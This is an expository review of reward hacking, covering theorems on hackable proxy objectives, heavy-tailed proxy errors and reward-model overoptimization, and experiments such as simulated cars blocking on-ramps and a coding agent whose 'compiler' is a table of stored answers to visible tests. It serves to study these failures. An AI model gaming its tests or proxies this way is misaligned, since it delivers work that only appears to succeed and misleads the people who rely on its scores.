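Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, the proxy and the true reward form a hackable pair, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable on the eight policies that each clean a fixed set of rooms.

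Even the second proxy fails if the robot can act at random. A robot that tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic, and cleans nothing else, has proxy and true values of (0.5, 0.5), while a robot that cleans only the kitchen has (0, 1). Switching from the second policy to the first raises the proxy value and halves the true value.

### Why mixing policies matters

Suppose the set contains every policy that tosses a coin, fair or biased, to choose between two other policies in the set, and then follows the chosen one. The proxy and true values of this mixture are averages of the two policies' values, weighted by the coin's probabilities. On a graph with proxy value on the horizontal axis and true value on the vertical axis, the policies therefore form a convex shape, which contains the straight line between any two of its points.

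If the shape has any area, it contains a small disc, and some point in the disc lies below and to the right of another. The policies at those two points make the objectives hackable. An unhackable shape must therefore be a line segment or a single point. A falling segment is hackable, and on a horizontal or vertical segment, one objective gives every policy the same value. The only nontrivial case left is a rising segment, on which the proxy equals the true objective apart from its scale and an added constant.

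This argument does not cover stationary policies, which choose each action from the current state alone and so cannot depend on an earlier coin toss. In a hallway, mixing "always go left" with "always go right" means picking a direction at random once and keeping to it. A stationary policy that gives each direction a probability of one half picks again at every step, so it wanders back and forth.

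Skalse and colleagues' first theorem extends the result to stationary policies in environments with finitely many states and actions. It applies to any policy set that contains an open set, meaning a policy and all others with close enough action probabilities. If neither objective is constant on such a set and the pair is unhackable, the two must rank all its policies identically. The proof relies on a policy's value being linear in its visit counts, the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state.

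The theorem still applies if the agent is restricted to the set of all policies within some margin of the best proxy value, or to the set of all nearly deterministic policies, because each set contains an open set.

A growing sieve of policy classes eliminates approximation error by coming arbitrarily close to every policy. By the theorem, if neither the proxy nor the true objective is constant and they do not rank all policies identically, some pair of policies makes them hackable. Values change continuously with action probabilities, so any pair close enough to that one also makes them hackable, and the sieve eventually contains such a pair. Every proxy that meets these conditions therefore becomes hackable at some finite stage and stays hackable from then on.

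### Finite policy sets

Skalse and colleagues' second theorem, which covers finite sets of policies, is more encouraging. These include the set of all deterministic policies in a finite environment. For any true objective, there is an unhackable proxy that is not constant and does not rank the policies exactly as the true objective does. To find one, they gradually turn the true reward function into its opposite. When two policies with different true values first become tied, no pair has yet reversed order, so the objective at that point is unhackable.

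*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that the original theorem omitted, which is that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. If they do, every pair becomes tied at the same moment and the proxy is constant. The simplest exception is a set of two policies. Any proxy must rank them correctly, rank them in reverse or make them equal, so no interesting unhackable proxy exists.

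The corrected theorem guarantees that a suitable proxy exists, but not that the designer's proxy is suitable. It also must be reapplied whenever the policy set grows, because adding even one policy can make an unhackable proxy hackable.

### Planning with an imperfect world model

An agent may have the right reward function but plan with an inaccurate model of its environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls two models exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. On any policy set that contains an open set, every pair of models is exploitable unless one model gives all policies the same value or both models give the same ranking.

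The earlier proof does not apply here because a policy's value is linear in the rewards but not in the model's transition probabilities. The new proof uses small changes to a policy. If the policy's values under the two models do not rise fastest in the same direction, some small change raises one and lowers the other. If the directions agree throughout an open set, the two models must rank all policies identically.

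Finite policy sets offer no general guarantee here. In one case with three policies, the first earns a reward at every step, the second never does, and the third only in one of two states. Every model ranks these policies in the same order, so exploitation is impossible, but so is a safe model with a different ranking. In another case, exploitation is possible with only two policies, because one action keeps the agent in a rewarding state, the other may lose that state forever, and the model confuses the two actions. It is an open question which finite sets allow a safe model that ranks policies differently.

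A weaker guarantee is possible if the agent does not plan too far ahead. Two models are ε-exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders and each favours its own choice by more than ε. Suppose each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest total variation distance between the models' predictions for any single action. With a discount factor γ, the agent plans about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. The models are not ε-exploitable on any policy set if this horizon is at most

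H = ((1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)) / 2.

If ε = 1, the reward for one perfect step, then a model with error δ = 0.01 is safe for 11 steps. A horizon of 101 steps requires δ = 0.0001. A simpler sufficient condition is a horizon below √(ε/δ), so planning ten times further requires a model about a hundred times as accurate.

Observing the environment can reduce δ but cannot correct a wrong objective. If δ shrinks like 1/√n, as errors in frequencies estimated from n observations do, the safe horizon can grow like n^(1/4). But δ is a maximum over all states and actions, so the agent needs n observations of each action in each state, including those it would prefer to avoid.

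### Picking the highest score

Searching a larger class also involves comparing more policies, and the selected policy's score tends to be too high. If 100 policies are equally good and their scores have independent standard normal errors, the expected largest error is about 2.5. With 10,000 policies, it is about 3.9.

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) relates it to overfitting, since the option that looks best on a sample is, on average, not as good as it looks. Auctions have a similar effect, called the winner's curse. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a review in which the winning bids for Alaskan oil leases in 1969 totalled $900 million, while the second-highest bids totalled $370 million. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01. Groups of six or seven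 bidders lost money in the experiments, while groups of three or four made some profit.

Testing the highest-scoring policy on fresh data reveals its real score if the errors are measurement noise, but not if they come from the proxy itself, because the policy will score just as highly on every new test that uses the proxy.

### Light and heavy tails

Whether selection still finds good policies depends on how likely extreme errors are. Suppose each candidate's proxy value is its true value plus an independent error, and the true values are standard normal. The table compares standard normal errors with errors from a Pareto distribution, which exceed any x above 1 with probability 1/x³. For the largest error, the table lists the mean in the normal case and the median in the Pareto case. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) shows that this median grows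 like a power of the number of candidates.

| Candidates | Largest normal error | Winner's true value | Largest Pareto error | Winner's true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 5.2 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 24 | 0.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 113 | 0.04 |

With normal errors, the winner keeps improving, although half of its score is error, but with Pareto errors, the winner from a million candidates is hardly better than a random one. The Pareto errors have a slightly smaller standard deviation (0.87 instead of 1), so a proxy's typical accuracy does not show how it will behave under selection.

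Comparing a candidate of true value 1 with one of true value 0 shows where the difference comes from. If the score needed to win is 10, the first needs an error of at least 9 and the second an error of at least 10. With normal errors, the first is about 15,000 times as likely to reach that score. With Pareto errors, it is only 37% more likely to do so, and if the required score is 100, only 3% more likely, so selection depends almost entirely on lucky errors rather than true value.

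*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both limits for errors that are independent of the true values. If the errors have heavy tails and the true values have sufficiently lighter ones, the average true value of candidates whose measured score exceeds a threshold approaches the overall average as the threshold rises. If the errors have light enough tails and the true values have no upper limit, this average grows without limit.

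Whether error is independent of true value matters as much as the tails. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, all the distributions are normal, but only candidates with true values between −1 and 1 have errors. Strong selection then picks these mediocre candidates, because error can raise their scores higher than true value raises anyone else's. (The paper gives the limit of their true value as 0. The limit is 1, but in either case true value stops growing.) *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes a dependence under which true value falls to zero, and does so faster when the errors have lighter tails.

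Kwa and colleagues also show that keeping a policy close to a trusted one may not help. Developers of language models often penalize KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's outputs depart from the original model's. When the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high proxy value at almost zero divergence but are no better than the original. They do this by very occasionally producing an extremely overrated output. The scores of two open reward models appeared mostly light-tailed, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the failures others have measured are more likely caused by dependence between error and true value.

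### Is unhackability too strict?

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It treats the two objectives symmetrically, so adding a policy with values (0, 4) to the three original policies makes the set hackable, even though a learner that maximizes the proxy would never choose it. It also ignores the size of the loss. A new policy with values (4, 2.9) makes the set hackable, but the learner loses only 0.1. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly objects that hackability does not determine whether the resulting policy is good, bad or catastrophic. Skalse and colleagues suggest counting only losses above some ε, or weighting pairs of policies by how likely the optimizer is to encounter them.

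Instead of comparing all policies, *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) compares policies to one base policy, such as typical human driving. A reward function counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Hacking occurs if optimizing the proxy produces a policy with a lower true value than the base policy. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times when people drive normally. But in simulation, self-driving cars trained to maximize it blocked the motorway's on-ramps so that traffic already on the motorway could move faster.

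Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain/σ_R ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain/σ_P − √((1 − r²)·χ²)).

The gains are relative to the base policy, and σ_R and σ_P are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under that policy. The χ² divergence measures how much the new policy's visits to states and actions differ from the base policy's, with a heavy penalty for visiting those that the base policy rarely visits.

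The bound applies to the example with normal errors, where the base policy picks a candidate at random and r is 0.71. For a policy that picks the best of N candidates, χ² is N²/(2N − 1) − 1, which grows roughly like N/2. The guaranteed gain peaks at 0.32 when N = 4, where the actual gain is 0.73. From N = 13 onwards the bound guarantees no gain, although the actual gain keeps rising. With Pareto errors, r is slightly higher, at 0.76, and a bound this conservative is justified.

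This guarantee is more useful than unhackability because it allows some optimization of an imperfect proxy. But χ² is infinite if the new policy ever does something the base policy never does, so when a class grows by adding new kinds of behaviour, the bound cannot cover the policies that use them. Staying close to the base policy can also prevent real improvement. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports that objectives based on Laidlaw and colleagues' method often could not both avoid hacking and reach the best policy.

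Limiting optimization may still be worthwhile. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study fixed objectives that score only outcomes. They give conditions under which a sufficiently capable optimizer does much worse than random behaviour, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about the true objective. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids this and produces valuable outcomes. The result depends on competent pursuit of an arbitrary goal being far more destructive than acting without information. That is plausible for an agent with wide powers, but much less so for a program that can only label inputs.

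### Repairing the objective with feedback

Data about the true objective can reduce Δ, unlike data about the proxy. In the cell example, someone who knows the correct labels could check a few of the inputs above 0.8 and discover the labeller's mistake.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) turns this into a repeated procedure. An agent optimizes the proxy, and people compare samples of its behaviour with samples from a reference policy. The procedure then fits a correction to the proxy, mainly by lowering rewards that were too high, and the agent optimizes the corrected version. In four simulated environments, using simulated rather than human preferences, the repaired objectives produced better policies than the reference. Repairing the proxy also took fewer comparisons than learning a reward function from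 scratch.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the agent's policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes a particular kind of noiseless preferences and comparisons between all the behaviours that the two policies can produce. The repaired and true objectives are therefore unhackable on the set containing only these two policies.

A set of two policies is the smallest on which hacking is possible, and adding a third can break the guarantee. In a simulation of insulin treatment for diabetes, the patient's results eventually got worse when the repaired objective was optimized for longer than it had been during the repair procedure. A learner whose policy class keeps growing would therefore need new feedback as it reaches policies that nobody has compared.

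## Experiments on capability and reward hacking

A larger policy class may contain a policy that does better on the proxy objective and worse on the true one, but training has to find that policy for reward hacking to occur. Experiments on whether more capable systems exploit their objectives more have produced conflicting results, partly because "more capable" can mean a larger network, a longer search or a better understanding of the task.

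### Larger networks in four simulations

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, carried out the first systematic study. They trained agents in simulations of road traffic, a city's response to COVID and insulin treatment for diabetes, and in the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards, trained networks of different sizes on each, and measured the true reward. In each environment, the largest network had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

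| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | True reward as networks grew |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | penalizes acceleration too little | did not fall |
| Traffic | penalizes lane changes too little | fell abruptly |
| Traffic | rewards speed instead of short journeys | fell abruptly |
| Traffic | measures speed only near the merge | fell abruptly |
| COVID | penalizes harm to health too little | did not fall |
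| COVID | ignores political cost | fell abruptly |
| Riverraid | gives smooth movement too little weight | did not fall |
| Riverraid | rewards survival without shooting | did not fall |
| Diabetes | counts health risk instead of cost | fell, but not abruptly |

Pan and colleagues call the abrupt falls phase transitions. When the proxy was average speed, small networks let their cars merge onto the motorway. Only the larger networks blocked the on-ramps, which made the average journey longer, as in the earlier example of self-driving cars. Such a sudden change would be expected if larger networks can represent a new policy with a higher proxy reward, as when a policy with values (4, 0) displaced one with (3, 3). It differs from the peak in double descent because the proxy reward keeps rising.

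Two of the five falls in true reward depend on a debatable choice of true objective. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks lowered the patient's health risk but used more insulin, and the true reward was the patient's total cost. At the study's prices, one emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin, yet the larger networks' treatment still cost more overall, which many patients would accept in return for the lower risk. In the COVID simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but the study counted this as a failure because early restrictions are unpopular.

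Pan and colleagues also varied three other kinds of capability, each in one environment. In Riverraid, longer training eventually lowered the true reward under the proxy that undervalued smooth movement, although larger networks had not. Letting cars control their acceleration more precisely lowered the true reward and left the proxy reward roughly constant. More COVID testing, which gave the agent better information, tended to lower the true reward slightly, with no clear effect on the proxy reward. The effect on reward therefore depended on which kind of capability increased.

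Abrupt falls in true reward are hard to foresee from the behaviour of smaller networks. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each of the three detectors they report scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks, where guessing scores 50%. The falls occurred even when proxy and true reward were positively correlated. Among the cases they checked, the correlation was negative only for the proxy that replaced journey time with speed.

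### Policy size and optimization pressure

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, separated a policy's size from how hard it is optimized. A reward model is a network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Gao and colleagues used one with 6 billion parameters in place of people, so they could measure the "true" reward exactly. They then trained smaller reward models on its judgements and used these as proxies.

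They then optimized language models against the proxies, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the true reward closely followed

d·(α − β·d) for best-of-n, and d·(α − β·log d) for reinforcement learning.

Both expressions rise and then fall. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Going from 1,000 samples to 60,000 only raises d from 2.4 to 3.2. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimized further before the gain began to shrink.

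Policy size had little effect on overoptimization. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher true reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but the true reward peaked at almost the same d for both, and the gap between proxy and true reward was also similar. Gao and colleagues had expected the larger policy to overoptimize faster. They tested only two sizes, and they warn that their formulas may fail for models capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

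An exact example from Wahi shows how search alone can produce this pattern. A fixed generator has five possible outputs, and the two with the highest proxy scores are rare and have low true value. Choosing the highest-scoring of eight samples raises the average true value from 0.31 to 0.68. The average then falls to 0.29 with 100 samples and 0.10 with 1,000, while the proxy value climbs to almost 1. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point as this kind of search intensifies.

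A newer scaling law has a plateau instead of a fall. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that true performance grows roughly like

√(min{log M, K}),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the allowed KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, letting the policy move further achieves nothing. Doubling the useful range of K requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 10,000 to 100 million.

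### More policy sizes, mixed results

Studies from 2026 varied policy size more widely while keeping the reward fixed. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found no effect of size. They trained models to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini checking each answer against a list of criteria. At regular intervals, they measured the share of criteria newly marked as met by GPT-4o-mini that three stronger models unanimously rejected. That share started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points for all three policy sizes, which were 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. With a better checker, the 7-billion-parameter policy's share stayed between 15% and 21%.

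In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found less hacking in larger models. They trained models that answer questions about images, using a reward that favoured refusing to answer. The hacking rate fell from 42.6% at 2 billion parameters to 18.3% at 32 billion, but 54.9% of the largest model's answers were worse than before reinforcement learning. The trend depended on the training algorithm. When the reward favoured one exact refusal phrase, the hacking rate was 67–68% at every size tested with one algorithm, but fell from 67.2% to 45.5% between 2 and 8 billion parameters with another.

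In contrast, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a hacking rate of 8% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 45–50% for base models with 7 to 8 billion. The results may disagree partly because models of different sizes exploit different flaws. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, so a proxy that overrates long answers may mislead them most.

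The effect of policy size can depend on the judge. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. With a judge that reasoned before choosing between two stories, the largest policy reached its best quality after about 130 of 460 training steps and then declined, while the two smallest peaked near the end. With a judge that answered immediately, larger policies reached higher quality. The reasoning judge had been more accurate on human-written stories.

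"Quality" here means another language model's rating, which could also be exploited. In one run with the judge that answered immediately, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated stage of training had the same opening line.

### Stronger coding agents, smaller gaps

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that write whole programs. The 30 tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent receives a written specification and visible tests that each check one feature. Hidden tests check combinations of features that the specification requires. The paper measures reward hacking as the gap between the pass rates on visible and hidden tests.

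Zhao and colleagues ran GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and several DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models, for a total of about 2,000 runs. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, passed more of the hidden tests and so had smaller gaps, but no model's average gap was zero, and some gaps were large. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 percentage points under all three search strategies.

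Longer programs had larger gaps. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program length, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

The most striking exploit was a C "compiler" that consisted of a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests. It passed 97% of those tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure selected the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

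Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote features that worked separately but not together. One database, for example, passed every visible test but 35% of the hidden ones. The gap between visible and hidden test scores could come from limited programming skill as much as from exploiting the tests, so the smaller gaps of stronger models are only partly evidence of less hacking. Adding visible tests for combinations of features reduced one database's gap from 35 points to 9, but it increased the C compiler's gap by 25 points.

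More search did not reliably help in an earlier study by the same group, in which agents tried to speed up code for graphics processors. Their changes often improved a visible speed test without speeding up the full training programs that used the code. The gap between the success rates on the two measures grew from 26.4 points after 10 steps to 57.8 points after 100.

### Why the results can differ

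Pan and colleagues' results are compatible with SpecBench's because the systems had different amounts of room to improve their measured scores. In the traffic simulation, small networks could already merge sensibly, and larger ones found more proxy reward by blocking the ramp. In SpecBench, even the weaker models nearly reached the maximum visible score, so extra ability could show up only in the hidden tests. The coding models also had a written specification and earlier training that covered what a compiler is for, whereas the traffic agents learned only from the proxy reward.

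Larger models usually have more capacity, more training and a better understanding of the task. Better understanding can make the intended solution easier to find, but it can also help a model notice a flaw in the test. Comparing a small commercial model with a large one changes all three at once, so *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, does not infer a general effect of scale from hacking rates across models.

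Training can greatly affect reward hacking even when capacity is the same. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compares DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share an architecture and initial training. After that, DeepSeek-V3 learned mainly from examples and exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned by reinforcement learning and did so in 13.9%. Their success rates were similar, at 77.8% and 81.2%. OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 both succeeded on about 88% of tasks, but o3's exploit rate was 11.8% and Claude Opus 4.5's was zero.

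Task difficulty also changes a given model's exploit rate. When Thaman made the honest solution harder and left the shortcuts unchanged, the rate rose in all 13 models, including the two that had never used an exploit on the standard tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports a similar pattern for most of its models and environments. But *Countdown-Code* (2026) found less cheating on a harder set of programming problems, perhaps because cheating successfully was harder there too. The deciding factor may be how difficult the exploit is compared with the honest solution, and greater capability can make either one easier.

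### Testing class growth itself

None of these studies enlarges a policy class while holding everything else fixed. Thaman comes close to the reverse experiment by removing some of the agents' options. Limiting which files the agents could read cut the exploit rate by 37%. A fuller set of protections, which included stricter checks on the agents' work, cut it from 6.5% to 0.8% and left the success rate almost unchanged. This is good evidence that the available actions affect the exploit rate. But Thaman did not train the models in the restricted environment, so the results do not show which policies further optimization would find there.

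Another way to vary the class is to change the rank of a low-rank adapter. An adapter is a trainable correction to a model's frozen weights, and its rank limits how complex the correction can be. Every correction of rank 8 is also available at rank 16, so the classes are nested. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) trained adapters of rank 1 to 256 on the same model with the same mathematics problems. Some high-rank adapters used only a small fraction of their rank, so training does not necessarily explore more policies when the class is larger.

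*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) compares a policy that shares its parameters across all prompts with one that has separate parameters for each prompt. Both had the same starting behaviour and training conditions, and both could earn reward for a wrong answer. As the share of prompts that accepted the same wrong answer rose from 1/64 to all of them, the shared policy's hacking rate rose from 2.5% to 16%. The separate policy's rate hardly changed, although separate parameters should make it at least as flexible. The difference probably came from how learning on one prompt affected the others, which counting the available policies would not capture.

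A direct experiment could start from one trained model and add tools in stages, so that every earlier policy remains available. The proxy, the true objective, the model and its training data would stay the same. Some of the added tools should allow an exploit and others should not. If only the tools that allow an exploit lowered the true reward, the cause would be the new policies they make available, not the number of tools.

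The amount of search is harder to hold fixed, because a larger class takes more effort to search equally well. The experiment should therefore compare agents twice, once with equal computation and once with proxy scores equally close to the best possible in each agent's class. It should also vary search effort within each class, and repeat the comparison with models that understand the task better or worse. *SimHack* (2026) already varies parts of the training recipe one at a time, including model size and the number of sampled answers, to predict when hacking begins.

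At each stage, the experimenters would need to measure the chosen policy's proxy and true values on data not used to choose it. They would also need to know the best true value available in each class, to distinguish an agent that finds a harmful new policy from one that merely misses a better one. They can calculate that best value exactly only in a small environment. Adding tools in small steps and repeating the runs would show whether a sudden fall in true value comes from a particular addition or from chance. Another group of agents should have all the tools from the start, to test whether expanding the class gradually leads to a different policy.
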